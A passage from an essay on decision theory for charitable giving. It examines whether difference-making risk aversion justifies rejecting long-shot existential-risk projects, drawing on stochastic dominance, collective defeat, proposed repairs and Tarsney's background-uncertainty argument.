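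Duffy's Twitter poll tested the fear of having no impact more directly, and many of the risk-averse respondents wanted more than a 5% chance of saving the 1,000 lives. Someone with the average inverse-S function who values every life equally would accept a chance as low as about 0.12%. If she also valued additional lives the way participants value additional money, she would need about 1.2%. The poll respondents may be unusual, or people may be more cautious with lives than with money. We can't tell which from an informal poll, but the result is a reason not to assume that attitudes to $30 prizes carry over to charity.

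### What people would endorse on reflection

A choice in an experiment may be a mistake that the person would want to correct. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) asked people to value lotteries and riskless payments divided up to look like lotteries. For example, a lottery might offer a 10% chance of $25, and the matching riskless payment would be 10% of $25 for sure. Participants showed the inverse-S pattern and loss aversion both for the lotteries and for the riskless payments. Oprea concludes that much of this behaviour comes from difficulty with complex options rather than from attitudes to risk.

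A reply, *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, attributes Oprea's result to a confusing design and traces the similarity between the two tasks to the 75% of participants who made errors on comprehension questions. Even if the reply is right, misunderstanding can easily look like an attitude to risk. Careless answers alone could produce part of the inverse S, because someone who picks a random value for a 10% chance of $30 will usually name far more than $3.

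Removing the mistakes would not settle how risk-averse people are. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of detecting mistakes: looking for specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they are in their choices, and checking whether the same behaviour appears in a related task where it is clearly wrong. The methods identified different choices as mistaken and had conflicting implications for which attitudes to risk are legitimate.

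Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes tried to change donors' reasoning by explaining expected value to some participants before they chose a charity. Too few of them donated for the results to show whether the explanation made a difference.

The experiments can still test arguments that defend a norm by appealing to how people ordinarily treat risk. The average participant inflates small probabilities, so the evidence on them doesn't support a donor who defends an exponent of 1.5 as ordinary caution. But if inflating a one-in-a-million chance eightyfold is an error, a donor can't use that tendency to justify funding a speculative project either. Loss aversion is more plausible as a principle, since many people believe on reflection that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. However, the experiments measured it mostly with people's own money, where that moral distinction doesn't apply.

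None of the giving experiments offered participants a donation that might harm the people it was meant to help, so the experiments provide no direct evidence on how donors weigh that risk. A better experiment would include such donations, keep participants' own money out of the choice, and let participants revise their answers after seeing the arguments on each side.

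## Arguments over whether difference-making risk aversion should decide

Experiments describe how people treat risk, but a donor must also decide whether her dislike of failing or doing harm should determine what she funds. Greaves and colleagues think this attitude conflicts with benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever makes the world better. People with this attitude will sometimes choose worse prospects for the world, and a group of them can end up with a result they all consider worse than another available one. Both problems affect the verdict that an existential risk project is worse than doing nothing.

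### Choosing worse prospects for the world

One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. Choosing a dominated option is hard to defend. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice that permits it, and Buchak's REU also forbids it.

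Greaves and colleagues use a coin toss to show that difference-making risk aversion does permit it. The table gives the goodness of the whole world in each case. They add a small bonus of unspecified size to B's better outcome, and the table uses a bonus of 1.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Choose A | 20 | 10 |
| Choose B | 10 | 21 |

Suppose a donor is choosing between two options, A and B, whose results depend on a fair coin toss. A gives the world equal chances of a total value of 10 or 20, and B gives it equal chances of 10 or 21, so B stochastically dominates A. But A is certain to add 10 to what would have happened anyway, while B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails. Under DMREU, a donor who squares her probabilities values A at 10 and B at 5.25. She would choose A with any exponent above about 1.07.

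The speculative project has the same structure. If the only possible outcomes are that humanity survives or dies out, the project dominates doing nothing, because on balance it lowers the probability of extinction by 0.87 in a million. A donor with an exponent of 1.2 still rates it at −900 lives and keeps her money, even though she estimates that giving would make humanity slightly safer.

Any project that would save or destroy the same future dominates doing nothing if its benefit-to-harm ratio, R, is above 1, because it is then more likely to avert extinction than to cause it. If DMREU or WLU rates such a project negatively, a donor who follows that rating chooses a dominated option. This doesn't apply if extinction isn't the worst outcome, as in Pettigrew's model, or if a backfire would destroy more than a success would save.

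A donor might reply that her preferences do respect stochastic dominance over the differences she makes. Greaves and colleagues agree, but they don't think this helps someone who wants to improve the world. They conclude that she can't defend her preferences as benevolence, though they don't call them wrong, because considerations other than benevolence may matter morally.

EDM avoids the objection only in some forms. A donor who assigns a probability to each estimate of the project's effect rejects the speculative project at exponents above 1.43. By her own probabilities the project still lowers the risk, so she too chooses a dominated option. A donor who has a range of estimates without probabilities can avoid the objection if the project raises the risk on at least one of them, because it then doesn't dominate doing nothing on every estimate she takes seriously.

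### Collective defeat

In another of Greaves and colleagues' cases, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe and a risky way of saving lives. The safe option saves two people but does a little harm. The risky option has an equal chance of saving four people or nobody, and if both men choose it, exactly one will succeed. Each man dislikes the chance of achieving nothing, so each chooses the safe option. Together they save four people and do some harm, but if both had taken the risk, they would have been certain to save four people without doing any harm.

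Greaves and colleagues call the general problem strong collective defeat. It occurs when people agree about the probabilities, but every stable combination of their choices is worse, whatever happens, than some other combination. A combination is stable if nobody would want to change only their own choice. They prove that this can't happen to people who all maximise the expected value of the same measure of goodness.

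People who are risk-averse about the state of the world can also defeat one another's aims if some are more cautious than others, but they could solve this by agreeing on how cautious to be. Rio and Renzo already agree about the odds, the value of lives and the right degree of caution, and they differ only because each wants to be the one who makes a difference.

The same thing can happen when the alternative is doing nothing. Suppose a thousand donors can each fund a different one of a thousand local health programmes. They know that ten of the programmes will save 1,000 people each, five will cause 1,000 deaths each, and the rest will achieve nothing, but they don't know which is which. If everyone gives, the programmes are certain to save 5,000 more people than they kill, so every donor would want all thousand to go ahead together.

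A donor considering a single programme might face a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 0.5% chance of killing 1,000, for an expected gain of five lives. With an exponent of 1.2, she rates it at about −2 lives and declines. Every other donor reasons the same way, so nobody gives, and 5,000 more people die than if they had all given. These donors aren't unusually cautious, since they would choose a 2.2% chance of saving 1,000 people over saving ten for certain.

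The example holds even if no one knows exactly how many programmes will fail. If the results were independent, the thousand programmes together would have about a 7% chance of doing more harm than good, but the same donors would still rate the whole set at more than +4,000 lives.

Difference-making ambiguity aversion can also produce collective defeat. Greaves and colleagues imagine two women betting on balls drawn from urns, one on black and the other on red. A winning bet on an urn with a known mix saves 10 lives, and a winning bet on an urn with an unknown mix does slightly more good. Both women prefer the known urn. But if both bet on the unknown one, exactly one of them will win, and the outcome is certain to be better. So a donor can't avoid the problem by switching from DMREU to EDM.

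### One grant or the whole programme

Under DMREU, a project's threshold rises with its chance of averting extinction, so a donor can reject every grant in a programme individually but approve of the programme as a whole. Suppose a foundation is considering a thousand independent grants, each with the same odds as the cautious project, and ten billion lives are at stake. The table shows how a donor with an exponent of 1.4 rates different numbers of grants.

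| What she evaluates | Chance of averting extinction | Rating (lives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 grant | 1 in 1 million | −120 |
| 10 grants | 1 in 100,000 | −560 |
| 100 grants | 1 in 10,000 | +9,600 |
| 1,000 grants | 1 in 1,000 | +475,000 |

The rating changes sign at about 30 grants. With the same grants, evidence and attitude to risk, the foundation's board funds nothing if it votes on each grant separately but everything if it votes once on the annual budget.

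Evaluating only the donor's own gift leads to collective defeat, though it seems natural because her gift is what she controls. Greaves and colleagues observe that Rio and Renzo could avoid the problem by considering the difference they make together, but ask why the group should contain only those two, since the same reasoning applies to the next person whose choices combine with theirs. Greaves and colleagues suspect that extending the group leads back to ordinary benevolence.

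Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues for a much wider unit. In one case, an official can either save 400 of 1,000 infected people for certain or take a 50% chance of saving them all. Many people would choose to save the 400. But if a hundred officials faced independent choices like this, the chance that they would save fewer people by all taking the risk than by all choosing the certain option would be less than 3%. Nearly everyone, including most risk-averse people, would want all the officials to take the risk.

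Zhao concludes that each official should take the risk even if her own choice is the only one she can affect. He argues that she should stick to the plan she prefers for her lifetime as a whole, because otherwise her separate choices add up to something she doesn't want. He also argues that if she would want everyone to follow a rule, she has no good reason to exempt herself.

Zhao's argument works well for the thousand health programmes but less well for extinction, because it requires many independent risks, so that successes and failures average out. Humanity can be saved from a particular extinction only once, so even a huge series of grants will most likely make no difference. Zhao also accepts an exception when one decision has far higher stakes than all the others, and he sets aside acts that violate moral constraints, including constraints against imposing a risk of harm on people.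 A project that might cause extinction could be either kind of case.

Combining grants also has a limit. If the probability of extinction is 10%, no programme can have more than a 10% chance of averting it. With an R of 7.8, even a programme that reached this limit would be net negative for a donor with an exponent above 1.67, meaning one who demands more than a 6.3% chance of saving 1,000 people. With an R of 90, the threshold would be an exponent of about 2.55, or a demand for a 16% chance.

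Whether donors assess a single grant or the whole programme therefore changes the decision only for those who are moderately cautious. For them, the whole programme seems the better unit, because each wants the programme to happen and a rule that stops them all from funding it defeats their shared purpose. A more cautious donor rejects the programme at any size. Assessing a wider unit removes the collective defeat for her, but she still chooses a dominated option.

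### Doing nothing as the baseline

St Jules is quite sympathetic to difference-making risk aversion, but in *Better difference-making views* he makes three objections to its standard form. The most basic is that it gives doing nothing a special status, when a consequentialist, who judges options only by their consequences, has no reason to treat it differently from any other option. St Jules compares this attitude to keeping one's hands clean at other people's expense.

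He also thinks the view may forbid almost everything. Any act changes the world in countless small ways, some of which may eventually cause or prevent a disaster such as a tornado. Suppose a tornado has a 50% chance of striking whether or not someone acts, but her action changes the circumstances in which it strikes. Her action doesn't change the overall probability of a tornado, but compared with doing nothing, it has equal chances of preventing one and causing one. A risk-averse person gives more weight to causing one. On this view, she should therefore do nothing, even if acting would also do a little good.

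Difference-making risk aversion can make even the safest charities look worse than doing nothing. Suppose a gift of malaria nets is certain to save two lives but, through untraceable side effects, also has a one-in-a-billion chance of averting a disaster that would kill ten billion people and an equal chance of causing one. These chances cancel out in expected value, but under DMREU with an exponent of 1.1, they lower the gift's value from two lives to about −8. The donor can avoid this conclusion by ignoring side effects she cannot predict, but then she needs a reason to count the equally speculative chance that an existential risk project will backfire.

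St Jules's remaining objection is that persuading someone else not to do something risky is also risky, because the adviser causes the loss of any benefits the action would have produced. He gives the example of persuading a large funder to support less work on changing people's diets, which may have huge good or bad effects on wild animals.

A donor with an exponent of 1.2 rates funding the speculative project at −900 lives. Suppose she learns that another donor is about to fund it. Talking him out of it would have a 1-in-a-million chance of causing an extinction that the project would have averted, and a 1-in-7.8-million chance of preventing one that it would have caused. She rates talking him out of it at about −12,000 lives. So she thinks that she shouldn't fund the project, but that stopping anyone else from funding it would be much worse.

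The same thing happens with her own plans. If she has already set up a monthly payment to the project, doing nothing may mean letting the payments continue, and cancelling them becomes the dangerous act. A net negative rating is therefore a reason to leave things as they are, but she can't infer from it that the world would be better without the project.

### Repairing the view

St Jules proposes several repairs. One is to rate the project against doing nothing, rate doing nothing against the project, and subtract the second rating from the first. Another, which he calls statewise sorting, is to rank each option's possible outcomes from worst to best before comparing the options, so that it no longer matters which circumstances lead to which outcome. He also suggests using a random choice among the available options as the baseline, or each option in turn.

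The next table applies these ideas to the speculative project under DMREU, with an exponent of 1.2.

| Version | Fund the project | Do nothing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −900 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Difference measured both ways | +11,000 | 0 | Fund |
| Statewise sorting | +530 | 0 | Fund |
| Random option as baseline | −500 | −6,000 | Fund |
| Each option as baseline, ruling out only options that never do better | −900 or 0 | 0 or −12,000 | Either is allowed |

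None of the repairs preserves the verdict that these projects are worse than doing nothing. When a project could either save or destroy the same future, treating the two options alike makes the choice depend on which outcome is more likely. The speculative project is more likely to avert extinction than to cause it, as are the cautious project and any other project of this kind with positive expected value.

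Statewise sorting is the most cautious of the versions that recommend funding. After sorting, the project turns extinction into survival in 0.87 cases out of a million and does harm in none. The donor still gives this small chance less weight than its probability, so the project loses about 94% of its expected value. She would probably prefer another charity, but she would no longer prefer doing nothing to funding the project.

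St Jules's idea of discounting extreme benefits and extreme harms alike also favours funding our two projects. It could still lead us to reject a project with positive expected value if a small harm were more likely than a huge benefit. For example, a project might regularly waste other people's effort but very occasionally save humanity. The discount would remove most of the benefit and little of the harm.

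These repairs have drawbacks. Statewise sorting loses much of the original appeal of difference-making, since the donor no longer asks what her gift would change in each possible situation. Under several other versions, whether one option beats a second can depend on whether a third is available. Some even favour long shots more than maximising expected value does. If the long shot is the baseline, choosing a sure benefit means a small chance of forgoing something enormous, and a person who strongly dislikes large losses may find that chance intolerable.

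### Clatterbuck's defence

Clatterbuck accepts that difference-making risk aversion can recommend dominated options, but considers whether there are good reasons to keep it anyway. She suggests some starting points for a defence, but doesn't think any of them is decisive.

One suggestion is that difference-making risk aversion may be a sensible strategy for people who ultimately care about the whole world. A donor can make an educated guess about what her gift will add, but she has no idea how much value the world will contain afterwards. So she might do best by looking for actions that probably help and avoiding those that might make things worse. Clatterbuck compares this to the utilitarian argument that everyone may be better off if each person looks after their own family, because people know more about the needs of those close to them.

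She recognises that the strategy fails if it makes the world worse overall, and that ignoring the background discards useful information. For example, someone who owes a bookmaker $1,000 should play it safe if they have $950 but take long shots if they have $100, and a millionaire has little reason to be cautious about a $10 bet.

Clatterbuck suggests a safeguard against choosing dominated options. She argues that if the rest of the world's value is independent of what the action achieves, one option can't dominate another when its own worst result is worse. Doing nothing seems to pass this test, because its worst result is no change, while the speculative project's worst result is extinction.

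But a project against extinction violates the condition of independence. It can avert extinction only if humanity would otherwise have died out, and cause extinction only if humanity would otherwise have survived, so its greatest benefit comes in the worst background and its greatest harm in the best. Once we account for this, the project dominates doing nothing, as we saw above. To see this, the donor needs to know only whether the project is more likely to avert extinction than to cause it, not the total value of the world. She has to estimate both chances for DMREU anyway.

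The strategy makes more sense if she distrusts those estimates. St Jules concedes that people who aim only at good consequences may do better by their own standards if they are averse to causing harm, since they may underestimate the value of cooperation and social norms, and he cites a recent large financial fraud as an example of what can go wrong. Slight optimism about the benefits would be enough to hide a negative expected value in a project like the AI fund in the 2026 donor model, whose R is at most 1.04, but the donor's estimates for a project with an R of 90 would have to be wrong by a factor of 90. Correcting the estimates is a better response to this distrust than using a high risk exponent, which would also penalise both projects for their long odds.

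Clatterbuck's other suggestions treat making a difference as valuable in itself. Greaves and colleagues suspect that people with these preferences want their own lives to be meaningful, which they consider a partly self-centred aim. Clatterbuck replies that we apply the same standard to others. She imagines a philanthropist, Jane, who moves millions of dollars from malnourished children to farmed insects, although Jane puts the chance that insects are sentient at 1%. An observer might well object that Jane has almost certainly achieved nothing, without caring whether her life is meaningful. Clatterbuck also finds it more plausible that meaning matters morally when a whole community is trying to achieve something.

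She also appeals to the idea that it matters who actually causes an outcome. Two people drive home drunk, each with a 10% chance of killing someone. One gets home safely and the other hits a child. Many people judge the second driver more harshly, although both took the same risk. Similarly, people may give more credit to someone whose action did some good than to someone whose action only made good more likely.

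The dominance objection assumes that only the goodness of the world matters, so it doesn't refute this view. Someone who cares about being the cause of good, or about not being the cause of harm, can accept worse prospects for the world in exchange. But she has to accept other consequences too. Greaves and colleagues describe Jon, who can help after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, he will save six people and fourteen will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. If making a difference is valuable in itself, Jon has some reason to hope that the landslide is severe. That hope can't affect the landslide, but it is hard to see as concern for the victims.

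It is also unclear whether caring about causation supports a negative rating. It may justify giving no credit to a project that lowered the risk of a catastrophe that was never going to happen. But such a project is merely futile, and as we have seen, futility alone never makes a project worse than doing nothing. To reach a negative rating, the donor must also think that causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent one. Many people do think this, but the distinction concerns harm, so it gives her no reason to treat a one-in-a-million chance of success as if it were one in 16 million, as DMREU does with an exponent of 1.2. If she gives extra weight only to harm, as in loss aversion, she should reject a project only when that weight exceeds its R.

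Finally, Clatterbuck suggests that improvement itself may be valuable. Many people prefer a life that starts badly and ends well to one that does the opposite, even if the total happiness is the same. Perhaps a world that improves is likewise better than one that declines. But this value depends on how the world changes, regardless of who is responsible. Extinction is a decline whether a project causes it or fails to prevent it, so a donor who cares about decline should want whichever option makes extinction less likely.

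### Uncertainty about everything else

Tarsney gives opponents of long shots a further reason to follow expected value. He proposes that we may need only one rule, stochastic dominance, under which an option is permissible unless another dominates it. This seems to allow almost any attitude to risk. Suppose someone can do nothing or take a gamble with a 50% chance of saving two people and a 50% chance of causing one death. Neither option dominates, since the gamble is more likely to save two people and doing nothing is more likely to avoid a death.

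The situation changes if she cares about the total value of the world and is unsure how much value there is apart from her choice. For any target level of total value, the gamble lifts the world to the target if it succeeds and the rest of the world falls short by up to two lives. It drops the world below the target if it fails and the rest of the world exceeds the target by less than one life. If her uncertainty is wide enough, she thinks the rest of the world is about twice as likely to be in the first range as in the second. The gamble then makes the world more likely to reach every target, so it dominates doing nothing.

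Tarsney proves a general version of this. The gamble dominates doing nothing if R is larger than the greatest factor by which the probability of background values changes over the range of the gamble's results, and if the background has fairly thick tails, meaning that extreme values don't become unlikely too quickly. In one illustration, he assumes a 95% chance that the background lies within 500 lives of its central value, which he considers much too narrow. If the gamble still has a 50% chance of causing one death but a smaller chance of saving two people, it has positive expected value when that smaller chance is above 25%. With this narrow background, it dominates doing nothing from about 25.2%.

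For a project that saves or destroys a future worth V, and the type of background distribution in his illustration, the condition is

R > e^(V/s),

where s measures the width of the uncertainty. The 95% range extends about 3s on either side of the centre. With ten billion lives at stake, the speculative project meets the condition if s is above 4.9 billion lives, which means a 95% range of about 15 billion lives either way. The cautious project needs less than half as much uncertainty. Someone who is unsure how many beings exist elsewhere in the universe, or how well animals' lives go, may easily be that uncertain.

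This version of the argument doesn't need the project's results to depend on whether humanity would have survived anyway. It also undermines Clatterbuck's safeguard, which works only if the background can't fall below some worst level. It can also apply to cases like Pettigrew's, where some futures are worse than extinction. In his model, preventing extinction raises the probability of the happy future a hundred times as much as it raises that of the miserable one. If the uncertainty about everything else is also on the scale of those futures, the Happy Future Fund dominates doing nothing, and even a donor who uses REU has to prefer it.

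The condition doesn't include the chance of success, because doing nothing offers no sure benefit. When the alternative does offer one, tiny probabilities weaken the argument. Suppose that Evie's gift can't backfire, but that she could instead save one life for certain. Her one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of saving humanity dominates the sure rescue only if s is at least a trillion trillion lives. With less uncertainty than that, Tarsney's rule lets her choose the rescue even if the gift has much higher expected value.

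Tarsney has applied the argument to the choice between existential risk work and charities with more certain benefits. He tentatively concludes that our uncertainty is probably wide enough to require existential risk work whenever it has the higher expected value. But he considers such cases borderline, since other reasonable probability estimates would lead to the opposite answer.

A more serious doubt applies even when the alternative is doing nothing. Tarsney's proof assumes that the background is independent of what the project achieves, but much of our uncertainty affects both. If we are wrong about which beings are conscious, or about whether most lives are worth living, we will misjudge the value of both the background and the project's results.

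Suppose there is an 80% chance that conscious life tends to go well. In that case, the rest of the universe has positive value, possibly a huge amount, and humanity's survival adds 10 units. There is a 20% chance that life tends to go badly, in which case the rest of the universe has negative value and survival subtracts 10 units. Survival is worth 6 units in expectation, but it makes things worse in every very bad universe. A project that helps humanity survive therefore raises the chance of the worst totals, so it doesn't dominate doing nothing, however wide the uncertainty is.

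A donor could try to restore independence by applying the argument separately under each view of life. On the hopeful view, the project would dominate doing nothing, and on the bleak view the reverse would hold. She would then need to weigh the two views against each other, and her attitude to risk could affect the answer again. But the risk she would be weighing is that humanity's future will be bad, not that her own gift will achieve nothing.
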